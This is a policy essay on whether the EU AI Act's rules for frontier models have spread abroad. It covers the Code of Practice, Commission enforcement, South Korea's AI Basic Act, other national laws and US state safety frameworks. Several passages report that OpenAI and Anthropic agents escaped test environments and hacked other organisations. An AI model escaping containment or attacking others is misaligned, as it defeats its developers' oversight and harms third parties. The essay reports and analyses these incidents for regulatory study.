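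Signing the EU code of practice is voluntary and has a modest legal effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) notes that codes of practice give no presumption of conformity, which a harmonised standard would. It also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act. Signatories can still point to the Code to show how they comply, while other developers have to find their own way to do so. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

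Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and, according to Outlook Business (2025), considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful. Meta did not sign the Code and complained that it restricts innovation. The best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list either. All these companies still have to obey the Act itself if they offer their models in Europe.

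### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, developers had legal duties but the Commission could not punish them for ignoring those duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate developers, order them to fix problems, and fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

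The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how an investigation works. Officials can demand access to the model's source code and weights (the numbers it learned in training), and at least as much access as the developer's own employees have. They can make the developer switch off any logging that would let it see what they are testing. They can appoint outside experts after checking whether those experts have had recent contracts with the developer. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings. A developer has at least 21 days to reply to preliminary findings against it.

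The Commission has powers that banking assessors mostly lacked, but few people to use them. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports, citing a Commission official, that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. According to a summary by Schwab and colleagues, Anton Leicht, a critic of the Act, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. The Trump administration has attacked the EU's digital rules more generally.

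The EU weakened other parts of the Act shortly before these powers began. In July 2026 it adopted a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The largest change delays the rules for most "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2028. The Omnibus also gave companies until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output of systems that generate text, images, sound or video and were already on sale. From the same day, it bans AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of people who have not consented.

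The duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office gained authority. With some exceptions, it alone now oversees products that a company builds on its own model. OpenAI, for example, deals with the same regulator for both its model and its chatbot.

The first known use of the new powers came in early September. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Commission asked some leading developers how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models. It also asked what access they give to outside evaluators and whether they follow those evaluators' recommendations. The Commission did not name the companies.

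By mid-October the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had got out of test environments during the summer and hacked other organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would say only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

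### Can EU law reach into the laboratory?

The Commission may not have the authority to act on these incidents. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during testing. Several lawyers therefore think the Act does not apply. Bloomberg's sources, however, think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

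The text of the Act offers some support to both sides on whether its duties apply before a model is sold. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a systemic-risk model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would add very little if the duty covered nothing before the sale. But the exemption covers "any" research, testing or development activity before that point, and it is hard to see how a company could breach its duties as a seller with a model it has not sold. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not describe an accidental escape. A developer would also have a weaker case for exemption if the model was already on sale in Europe at the time of the test.

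How the exemption is interpreted greatly affects how far EU rules reach into AI development outside Europe. On a narrow reading, EU law covers how American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic contain a model on their own computers before anyone in Europe can use it. On a broad reading, little of the Act applies to a model until it is ready for launch.

### The 2022 forecast

Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in August 2022 that parts of the AI Act would spread both through companies and through other countries' laws. The Act was then a proposal with no specific duties for general-purpose models. They expected rules to spread through companies because they thought the EU met most of Bradford's conditions, including market size, strict rules and regulatory capacity. They also expected demand for many AI products to hold up even if compliance made them more expensive or less useful, and thought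 that making separate EU and non-EU versions of some products would cost too much.

They expected the EU to have more influence than the United States or China. They thought the United States was unlikely to pass stricter laws, and companies often made separate products for the Chinese market anyway.

Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident in their predictions about high-risk systems, which they estimated at 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market. They expected companies to sell EU-compliant medical devices and some worker-management systems abroad, but thought this less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. These predictions can't be tested yet because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The postponement counts a little against the forecast, because Siegmann and Anderljung had listed regulatory capacity as one of the EU's strengths, and the rules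 were delayed partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

They were more tentative about what they called foundation models, general-purpose models that other companies build on. They suggested that developers might make these models meet EU requirements by default so that customers' products would comply too. They also noted that lawmakers might add duties for such models, which lawmakers later did. Anderljung then helped write the practical detail of those duties as a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code. Although they treated this part of the forecast as a side issue, it is the part that anyone can now test.

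### Does the law change the model or only the paperwork?

Two writers have reached opposite conclusions about whether the AI Act will spread as the GDPR did. Schwab and colleagues set out both arguments.

Christoph (2026) argues that companies can confine compliance with the AI Act to Europe much more easily than compliance with the GDPR. To meet the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that collect and store personal data, and afterwards they had no financial reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. An AI company can sell the same model everywhere, with a full risk assessment for European customers and whatever documents local law requires for customers in other countries. The company has already done the expensive part, which is building the model. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because EU law may eventually require changes to the model itself. Even then, the EU would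 have to specify those changes early enough for developers to build them in.

Iradukunda (2025) argues that the Code's safety measures already apply to the model, not the products around it. Customising a model for each market would cost too much, so a developer that signs the Code will follow it everywhere.

The two disagree less than they seem to. Christoph is mostly describing ordinary AI products, while Iradukunda is describing the frontier models that Christoph sets aside. For those models, the answer varies with the measure:

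| Measure | Can a developer limit it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Not easily. The results are about the model, which is the same everywhere. |
| Protecting the weights from theft | No. A copy stolen from a server in Texas is as dangerous as one stolen in Ireland. |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Yes, at some cost. The developer would need two versions, though adjusting a finished model is far cheaper than training a new one. |
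| Filtering questions and answers | Yes, cheaply. The filter is separate software and can check which country a user is in. |
| Incident reports and documentation | Yes, at almost no cost. |

A developer could exploit a loophole in the testing rules by releasing its model in America, spending three months testing it to the EU's standard, and only then launching in Europe. Americans would have an untested model in the meantime. The developer would lose three months of European sales, but it might accept that if a rival was about to release something better. Iradukunda's argument is therefore strongest for security, and it holds for testing only as long as developers launch everywhere at about the same time.

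Even when a developer cannot easily confine a practice to Europe, EU law may not be the reason it follows that practice elsewhere. Suppose a developer already runs twenty tests on every model, and the EU begins to require fifteen of them. The tests benefit customers in Brazil, but EU law has changed nothing there, except perhaps by making it harder for the developer to stop running them.

### What developers did before and after the Code

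The leading developers had safety frameworks before the Code. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft followed by February 2025, after companies made a joint pledge at a summit in Seoul. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's third draft with what companies had already published. For most of the safety and security measures, it identifies relevant passages from at least five companies. A passage in a policy does not prove that a company follows it, and a vague promise may be counted as matching a much more demanding measure. Still, much of the Code was familiar to the companies that signed it. Its drafters could also read the companies' frameworks, so American developers probably had some influence on the Code.

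Developers' policy changes since the Code came out are, at best, suggestive evidence that it affects what they do outside Europe. In September 2025, two months after the Code's release, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers its framework covers. Manipulation is one of the Code's four required risks, and DeepMind's framework applies to its models wherever Google sells them. This is the best sign of a European rule affecting a developer's worldwide policy, though DeepMind had been researching manipulation for years and might have added it anyway. In April 2025, when manipulation was already in the draft Code, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list of risks its framework tracks. It later signed the Code, which obliged it to assess manipulation for the AI Office. A company in that position can write one policy for the world and add to it for Europe, much as Christoph would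 expect.

Having a safety framework is not evidence that a developer is following the EU. Meta had one even though it refused to sign the Code. xAI published its finished framework in August 2025, about three weeks after it agreed to sign the Code's safety and security chapter, but it had published a draft in February and made the Seoul pledge the year before.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the whole Code about a year before the summer's incidents, in which their agents broke out of test environments. The Code may have led them to take precautions that prevented something worse, but signing it did not make their containment reliable.

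If EU law were changing models for everyone, developers would release the same models everywhere at about the same time. They often have, but there are well-known exceptions. Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator had asked questions. In September 2024, Meta released versions of its Llama 3.2 model that could interpret images, under a licence that barred people and companies in the EU from using them directly. Apple held back several AI features in Europe that year, blaming EU competition law.

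All three cases happened before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, and in most of them the main obstacle was privacy or competition law. They are therefore weak evidence of what those duties do, but they show how easily a company can treat Europe differently. Meta needed only a few lines in a licence. All three companies gave Europeans the product late or not at all, instead of making a safer version for Europe and then selling it to everyone.

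On this evidence, Iradukunda is right that a developer cannot easily confine the most important safety work to one market. But the extra work that EU law has caused looks small so far. That could change if the Commission uses its access to a model to find a weakness and orders the developer to fix it. The developer could leave the weakness in the version it sells outside the EU, but that would be hard to defend in public.

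### Companies that cite the AI Act

Supporters of the Brussels effect can point to a much larger dataset, which the Thomson Reuters Foundation published in 2026. It contains information on AI policies from 2,973 companies worldwide. Of the companies that cited the AI Act, 47 percent were headquartered outside the EU. The foundation called this evidence of a Brussels effect, although not yet a broad one, according to Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*.

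Only about 96 companies, roughly 3 percent of the whole sample, were non-EU companies that cited the EU AI Act. About 386 companies, or 13 percent of the sample, had a formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53 percent, or about 205, cited the Act, and 47 percent of that group were non-EU companies. About 34 of the non-EU companies, or 35 percent, were American.

The 47 percent also depends on how many companies in the sample are from outside the EU. If three-quarters of them are, then about 4 percent of the non-EU companies cite the Act, compared with about 15 percent of the EU ones, and the same data would show that location matters a lot to whether a company cites it.

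Many of the 96 may simply be obeying the law. Hajdari writes that the non-EU companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but also that the Act covers foreign companies whose AI systems people use in the EU. North American interest came largely from technology and healthcare firms that do a lot of business in Europe. If an American firm mentions the Act because it sells software in France, the mention isn't evidence that it treats its customers in Ohio the same way, as de facto spread would require.

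A citation also does not show that the company changed anything. A firm that had reviewed its AI systems for years could add a sentence about the Act to its annual report and be counted as citing it. Non-EU companies that cite the Act are more likely than EU companies to have an AI strategy and board oversight, but they may be large, well-organised firms that would have had both anyway. Practices that take more effort are rare. Only 12.4 percent of companies worldwide require a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those have not worked out how to do it. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four check whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

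The study of website tracking under the GDPR was more convincing because it measured what websites did before and after the law took effect, including websites the law did not cover. A similar study of frontier AI would compare how a developer tested its models before and after August 2025, especially any it sold only outside Europe. If a company that had signed the Code tested those models as thoroughly as the ones it sold in Europe, and had not done so before the Code existed, that would be good evidence that the EU's rule had spread. Most of the 2,973 companies use AI that somebody else built, so their disclosures don't show whether EU rules changed what the few that build frontier models do outside Europe.

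## Which countries have put EU-style rules in their own law?

Few countries have put anything like the EU's rules for frontier models into their own law. South Korea has come closest, though it followed the United States in setting its compute threshold. Kazakhstan, Vietnam and Peru have passed AI laws that resemble the EU's AI Act, but mostly its rules on how people use AI, which require little of companies that train frontier models. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would go further, but none had passed by the end of July 2026.

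### What twenty middle powers have enacted

The most detailed evidence comes from Schwab and colleagues, who searched the laws, guidance and strategies of their twenty middle powers in June and July 2026. They kept 101 documents that either define general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or respond to risks specific to it. Some of these were bills that had not passed. The 101 documents contain 382 provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions or incident reporting.

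The researchers also made 205 records of searches that found nothing. Most trackers list only the rules that exist, so a country without a reporting duty looks the same as one that nobody checked. An AI model, Claude Opus, helped extract 471 of the 587 records, and the researchers checked each of those against the original text.

Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, together just over half. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own, although EU law applies directly in two of them, France and Germany. The ten also seem to include the United Arab Emirates, whose only binding provisions apply inside a financial free zone in Dubai.

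A country can publish a great deal about general-purpose AI and bind almost nobody:

| Jurisdiction | Provisions | Binding | Whom the binding ones address |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44 | 12 | Mainly online services and people who commit crimes |
| United Arab Emirates | 32 | 2 | Firms in a Dubai free zone |
| Japan | 25 | 0 | Nobody |
| India | 20 | 1 | Online intermediaries, such as social networks |
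| South Korea | 16 | 8 | AI companies, including model developers |
| Israel | 8 | 0 | Nobody |

Brazil's 18 binding provisions come from rules on courts, elections and crime. One requires Brazilian courts to report harmful events involving generative AI within 72 hours, which is stricter than most rules in other countries. But none of the 18 requires a developer to assess, test or report on a frontier model. Outside the EU, only South Korea has a binding duty of that kind that applies across the whole economy.

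Schwab and colleagues made one record for each section of a document, so a law with many short sections counts for more than the same law divided into a few long ones. They counted a reporting duty only if it applied after serious harm had happened, so a requirement to report near misses would not count. Their framework draws on the AI Act, and to offset this they used a lower threshold for "systemic risk" than the EU does. They also chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately, so the 22 percent figure is not a worldwide estimate.

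The EU AI Act classifies systems by use, for example as "high-risk", and separately classifies general-purpose models by what they can do. Outside Korea, the jurisdictions in the sample that followed the Act took up only the high-risk classification, and none adopted the EU's model classification by name.

Of the 52 definitions that Schwab and colleagues collected, 27 use the term "generative AI" and only eight use "general-purpose AI". A definition of generative AI usually describes what a system produces, such as text or images, so it covers a small image generator as well as a frontier model. Only the EU and Korea use training compute, a measurable property of the model, to decide which models their rules cover.

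Timing may explain part of this. EU lawmakers agreed on the duties for general-purpose models only in December 2023, so a country that began drafting in 2022 had only the high-risk rules to copy. Those rules are also easier for most governments to apply, because local regulators have authority over the hospitals, banks and employers that buy high-risk systems.

### South Korea: a European structure and an American number

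South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Korean officials called the law's safety duties for frontier AI a world first (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). The EU's duties had applied to new models since August 2025, so Korea was first only among individual countries.

The act has three sets of duties, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI or "high-impact" AI, meaning systems for sensitive areas such as healthcare and hiring. Companies that offer high-impact AI must also manage its risks and keep a human in charge. The third set covers "high-performance" AI, Korea's name for frontier systems.

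The act contains little detail. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes four layers of rules. The act creates the duties, a presidential decree sets the thresholds, ministerial notices specify what companies must document and when they must file it, and non-binding guidelines supply checklists and examples. A company with a high-performance system must manage the system's risks throughout its life and send the results to the science ministry. The law also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market, including conduct by American developers.

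These duties cover less than the EU's. Schwab and colleagues found that the Korean act names no catastrophic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control, whereas the EU's code of practice makes developers consider both. Neither the act nor its decree sets up a channel for reporting serious incidents. A draft notice that might fill part of the gap was under consultation in the summer of 2026.

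Whether Korea makes developers test their models is less clear, but it probably does not. Schwab and colleagues write in their summary that only the EU has a binding duty on developers to evaluate a model, but in their detailed results they add Article 30 of the Korean act, which covers verification and certification. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, describes outside certification in Korea as optional, which supports the summary.

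Korea's penalties are also far smaller than the EU's. CEPA gives the maximum fine as 30 million won, or about €21,000. The EU could fine a developer with sales of €20 billion nearly 30,000 times as much. The Korean government has said it will wait at least a year before fining anyone. No frontier developer will change how it trains a model to avoid a €21,000 fine. Korean officials can also order a company to fix a problem, which may matter more to a developer with many Korean customers.

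#### Where Korea got its rules

Korea's lawmakers merged nineteen bills into the act, so there is no single draft to compare with the EU's text. Like the EU's law, the act sets heavier duties for riskier systems, and its "high-impact" category is close to the EU's "high-risk" category. These similarities suggest EU influence, but a government could also develop risk tiers independently.

The evidence on the compute threshold is much better. Korea followed the American number, 10^26 operations, which is ten times the EU's figure. In explaining the choice, the science ministry referred to regulatory trends abroad and gave the American standard as its example. President Biden had used that number in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before Korea set its threshold. California put the same number into a state law in September 2025.

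Some of the law came from Korea itself. Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a representative in Korea, as they must in the EU. But the draft decree took two of its size tests, total revenue of 1 trillion won and one million daily users, from Korea's privacy law and added a new one for revenue from AI services, according to Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act*.

#### One model under both laws

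Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and sells it in both places.

This is three times the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the EU presumes systemic risk and applies the heavier duties unless the developer rebuts the presumption.

In Korea, the same model is outside the high-performance class because it has used only 30 percent of the required 10^26 operations. The decree also requires that the model be state of the art and that its risks be severe enough, and a model must meet all three conditions to be in the class.

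Now suppose the developer trains a larger model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The EU's presumption applies again. The model also meets Korea's compute threshold, but Korea's safety duties still do not apply if the model is no longer among the most advanced or its risks are not severe enough.

Korea's compute threshold is ten times the EU's, but frontier training compute would grow tenfold in only about twenty months if it keeps doubling every six months. On compute alone, Korea's law would therefore cover the largest models less than two years after the EU's did.

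Korea's two extra conditions make a more lasting difference. Korea covers a model above the threshold only if it also meets both of them, while the EU covers any model above its threshold until the developer shows that it should not be covered. Korea's state-of-the-art test should also let older models drop out of coverage, which the EU's fixed threshold cannot do.

South Korea's law is the only economy-wide law of this kind outside the EU in Schwab and colleagues' sample. When it took effect in January 2026, Korean officials believed that no existing model met its definition, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. Compute alone probably does not explain this, because Epoch AI had estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which came out in 2025. Officials may have lacked a confirmed figure, or the model may have failed one of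 the other conditions.

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank close to the technology industry, calls the compute threshold a blunt instrument and argues for rules based on how systems perform. This seems a bit unfair to the final version, whose three conditions use compute roughly as Heim and Koessler recommended, as a first filter. ITIF's criticism of the paperwork is stronger, because a company can file a risk management plan without showing the ministry that its model is safe.

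### Kazakhstan, Vietnam and Peru

Three other countries have passed AI laws that look European. None of these laws does much about frontier models.

Kazakhstan's AI law took effect in January 2026. It sorts AI systems into three levels of risk, and its list of banned practices is very close to the EU's. Both lists include manipulating people without their awareness, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, scoring people by their social behaviour, and using biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions. Drafters could have come up with a few of these bans independently, but the similarity of the whole set is hard to explain unless they used the EU's list. One difference is that Kazakhstan allows systems that read people's emotions if those people consent, whereas the EU bans such systems in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

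These rules all concern what people do with AI. Kazakhstan does not use training compute to identify the most capable models, and a developer could comply with every ban on the list without testing whether its model can help someone make a nerve agent.

Vietnam's National Assembly passed its AI law in December 2025, and the law took effect in March 2026. An early draft had four levels of risk, as the EU's AI Act is usually said to have, and dealt separately with general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a term taken from the EU. The final law has three levels of risk and focuses on AI systems and their effects on people. Vietnam's drafters therefore knew about the EU's rules for general-purpose models but kept only the part of their draft about systems.

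Peru passed a law to promote AI in July 2023, before the EU had finished its AI Act, and in 2025 it issued a detailed regulation with lists of banned and high-risk uses. CEPA counts two Peruvian AI laws that echo the EU's, plus seventeen bills, but adds that analysts doubt the country has the oversight to enforce them. Schwab and colleagues, however, found only some prohibitions, in a criminal statute. They found no rules on risk assessment, evaluation or incident reporting, and no definition of general-purpose AI.

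Both accounts can be right, because CEPA looked at AI law in general, while Schwab and colleagues looked only for rules aimed at general-purpose models. Peru, for example, has copied much of the AI Act but has no rules for frontier developers.

### Bills that have not passed

The four bills in Schwab and colleagues' sample are more ambitious than the laws that have passed. If enacted, they would put binding duties on companies that supply AI models, which only the EU and Korea now do across the economy.

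Brazil's bill is the furthest along. A senator introduced it in 2023, and the Senate passed it in December 2024. It divides AI systems into "excessive", high and lower risk, much as the EU does with its banned and high-risk systems. Brazil also documented the bill's sources unusually well. The commission of legal experts that wrote the first text drew on a study of AI regulation in more than thirty OECD countries. The drafters had therefore looked well beyond Europe, and some of the resemblance may come from sources the EU also used.

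The bill would make AI suppliers assess risks and report serious incidents, but it leaves the reporting deadline to regulators, who have not set one. CEPA noted in 2025 that industry pressure had already weakened some of the high-risk rules. The bill was still in committee at the end of July 2026.

Chile's AI bill is the clearest case of direct borrowing, but perhaps also the least likely to pass. The government sent it to Congress in May 2024, and a Chilean expert told Schwab and colleagues that the government's later substitute text closely followed the EU's AI Act. Academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed the bill at the public hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Two Chilean experts expected it to go no further in its present form.

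The origins of the Kenyan and Nigerian bills are harder to trace. Kenya's bill, which reached the Senate in February 2026, would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers and require suppliers to assess risks. Nigeria's AI rules are part of a much larger bill on the digital economy. Under both bills, a regulator would accredit the people who audit AI systems. Schwab and colleagues think this arrangement comes from financial and standards regulation. The duties on suppliers resemble those in EU law, but there is no other evidence that they came from there.

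Canada proposed EU-style rules but did not enact them. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, when the EU's law was still a proposal. In November 2023 the responsible minister proposed amendments that would bring the bill closer to the EU's approach and add duties for general-purpose systems, which is strong evidence of EU influence. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, and Canada now relies on voluntary measures. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the country's voluntary code carries little weight because major frontier developers have not signed it. The same expert did not expect Canada to return to a general AI law, because the government's priority is to turn Canadian AI research into business.

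Park (2023) described the EU, Canada and Brazil as favouring one broad law for all AI, while countries such as the UK and Switzerland preferred separate rules for separate uses. Three years later, only the EU has such a law. In *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*, Simpson calls the passage of the AI Act a high-water mark and sees a wider, more recent trend towards lighter rules in the name of competition and innovation.

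The most demanding bills come mostly from countries with small AI industries, while richer countries with more AI companies have preferred voluntary rules. A government with few AI companies has less to lose from a strict law, but it also has less power to make a foreign developer obey one. Schwab and colleagues note the pattern but say they cannot explain it with their data, and four bills are weak evidence for any theory.

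### Countries that chose something else

Norway and Switzerland make a good comparison because both sell a lot to the EU without belonging to it. Norway is incorporating the AI Act into its own law, according to CEPA. It belongs to the European Economic Area, whose non-EU members adopt most of the EU's market rules in return for access to the single market, so Norway is adopting the Act more because of an existing treaty than because of the Act's merits.

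Switzerland has no such obligation and decided not to copy the AI Act. It plans smaller changes to existing laws so that it can join the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which contains nothing specific to frontier models. An expert who reviewed the Swiss entry for Schwab and colleagues thought the country has so few rules of its own because it relies on the Act's reach abroad. Swiss companies that sell in the EU have to follow the Act anyway, and if developers test one model for all of Europe, Swiss customers get the tested model without a Swiss law. Siegmann and Anderljung expected de facto spread to make de jure spread easier, but in Switzerland it may have made a new law seem unnecessary.

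In July 2024 the new UK government said it would seek to put legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. Two years later, Schwab and colleagues found no such requirement. The UK's twelve binding provisions come from two statutes, one on online safety and one on crime, and none applies to developers as such. The UK's AI Security Institute tests only the frontier models that companies agree to submit.

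The study lists no binding provisions for Japan, but this probably understates what companies there have to do. Under a 2026 guideline, ministries that buy generative AI use check sheets to make suppliers test their systems before release and again after a major update. A company that does not want government contracts can ignore the guideline. But a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that businesses take ministry guidance to mean "obey", even when it has no legal force. In 2025, Japan also passed a law to promote AI, which has no penalties for companies that fail to cooperate.

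Singapore has published thirteen documents and 27 provisions, more than almost anyone else in the sample. These include detailed methods for attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and a voluntary testing framework that covers chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Developers face no penalty for ignoring this testing guidance. Chee (2026) reported in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* that Singapore was still relying on voluntary frameworks and rules for particular sectors in September 2026.

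Australia also decided against a dedicated AI law, according to the University of Zurich's database of national AI policies, but that may change. Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, list an "AI Kill Switch and Data Centre Control Bill" among the new proposals of September 2026. The EU's AI Act has no kill-switch rule or data-centre licensing, so if Australia does legislate on frontier AI, it may not model its law on the Act.

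CEPA collects several explanations for why so few countries have copied the AI Act. One is that the Act is hard to copy. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo describes it as a patchwork of product-safety checks, rights assessments and voluntary codes, and even European lawyers struggle with it. It also makes companies pay for assessments before they sell anything, which puts off governments that want start-ups. And most governments see AI as an opportunity, whereas they never saw the misuse of personal data as one.

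CEPA gives less attention to what a country would gain by copying the AI Act. A country that copied the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, could hope for free transfers of data from Europe, but the AI Act offers no comparable reward. An AI developer in Brazil would have to meet the Act's requirements to sell in Europe whether or not Brazil had passed a similar law. The lack of a reward removes one of the best reasons for copying the Act, and may discourage countries more than its complexity does, since dozens of them used the GDPR as a model even though it is also complex.

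### Would copying the AI Act be a mistake?

The legal scholars Marco Almada and Anca Radu argued in *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024) that the AI Act's influence abroad could work against the EU's own aims. Their argument starts from the Act's basis in EU product-safety rules, under which a manufacturer checks that a product such as a toy or a lift meets certain requirements before selling it. This works well for defects that the manufacturer can find in advance, but less well for protecting people's rights. Whether hiring software discriminates, for example, depends on who uses it, on whom and for what, so a check before sale may miss the discrimination.

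Within the EU, other laws cover some of that gap, including the GDPR, anti-discrimination law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. A country that copies only the AI Act gets the product-safety rules without those laws, so its citizens might have less protection than Europeans do under what looks like the same law.

This argument works well for high-risk systems but less well for frontier models. The dangers that the EU's model rules address are closer to product defects, which are roughly the kind of problem product-safety law was designed for. If a model can explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, it can do so for every customer in every country, and a test before release has a decent chance of detecting that ability.

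Countries have also copied the EU less than was feared. Korea left out the EU's heavy checks before launch, and Chile's close copy of the EU rules has stalled. The three countries that have enacted laws like the EU's are a more serious worry, especially if their courts and data protection authorities are weaker than Europe's.

The AI Act mostly leaves testing to the developer. This weakness matters for frontier models and is now widespread, although countries didn't need the EU's example to adopt the same approach. In Schwab and colleagues' sample, 90 of the 136 provisions on evaluation involve self-assessment, and only 30 allow for an independent tester. Most provisions also name a type of test without specifying what would count as failing it. A country that copied these provisions into binding law would invite mock compliance.

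A different objection is that countries without a frontier developer should not try to regulate development at all. Schwab and colleagues describe Anton Leicht's argument that the AI Act has faltered and that no international agreement can bind a US government that sees control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. He also argues that the EU used to get away with regulating foreign technology companies partly because few people were paying attention, which is no longer true. He concludes that middle powers would do better to govern how people use AI within their own borders.

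Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found, most (90) ban a use of AI, while 24 ban a capability and 13 ban a harmful outcome. About half of the bans on uses are legally binding, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. This supports Leicht's view of what is practical. A government can fine a local bank or prosecute a resident who makes sexual deepfakes, but it has much more trouble enforcing rules against a laboratory in San Francisco.

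Rules on use mostly take effect after somebody has misused the model. That may be good enough for fraud or deepfakes, but it is too late for a biological weapon, and anyone planning to build one is already breaking the law and won't be deterred by another ban. Rules on use also do nothing about a model that escapes from a test environment before anyone has bought it. Leicht may be right that middle powers cannot do much about these dangers, but rules on use are still not a substitute for addressing them.

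Governments can also influence developers without regulating development directly. They can refuse to buy a model unless the supplier shows how it tested the model, as Japan's guideline does for its ministries. Leicht separates purchasing conditions of this kind, which treat all suppliers alike, from conditions that favour domestic firms, which he thinks would leave these countries further behind. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction in their sample that had imposed such protectionist conditions.

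A country can also rely on another regulator's power. Iradukunda suggests that governments keep their own databases of serious AI incidents, using the same categories of harm as the EU's code of practice, and share them with the EU's AI Office. Kenya, for example, could not force an American developer to withdraw a dangerous model, but it could send evidence to an authority that can order the model off the EU market. The EU would still decide whether to act on that evidence, and Iradukunda acknowledges that the better-resourced partner tends to set the agenda.

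## How did companies' safety policies become law in US states?

AI companies were the first to publish safety frameworks, and three US states now require the largest companies to do so. California was first, in September 2025. New York rewrote its law to match California's, and Illinois added a requirement for yearly outside audits. Most frontier developers are American, so these states can regulate them far more directly than Brazil or Kenya could. But under these laws, each company writes the commitments it must follow and can later change them.

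### The companies' own promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made safety pledges at the White House. Eight more joined in September. They promised to test their models before release, protect the weights from theft and publish what the models could and could not do. The companies meant the pledges to last only until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, according to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023).

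Anthropic published the first safety framework that September. It sorted models into levels of danger, an idea borrowed from biology laboratories, which must follow stricter rules when they handle more dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to test models for dangerous abilities during training, and to pause training if a model was getting close to the next level and the safeguards for that level weren't ready. OpenAI's first framework, published three months later, had a stopping rule too. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk score was "medium" or lower with the safeguards in place.

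At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish similar frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would define the risks it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that limit. The commitments extended this rule to companies that had no framework yet, such as Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Several of the sixteen missed the deadline. Each company still chose its own limits, and nobody could punish it for ignoring them.

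### California makes the framework compulsory

California's first attempt to regulate frontier developers went further than the companies' own safety policies. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. Their final report, in June 2025, emphasised transparency and reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report encouraged Wiener to put its findings into a new bill, SB 53.

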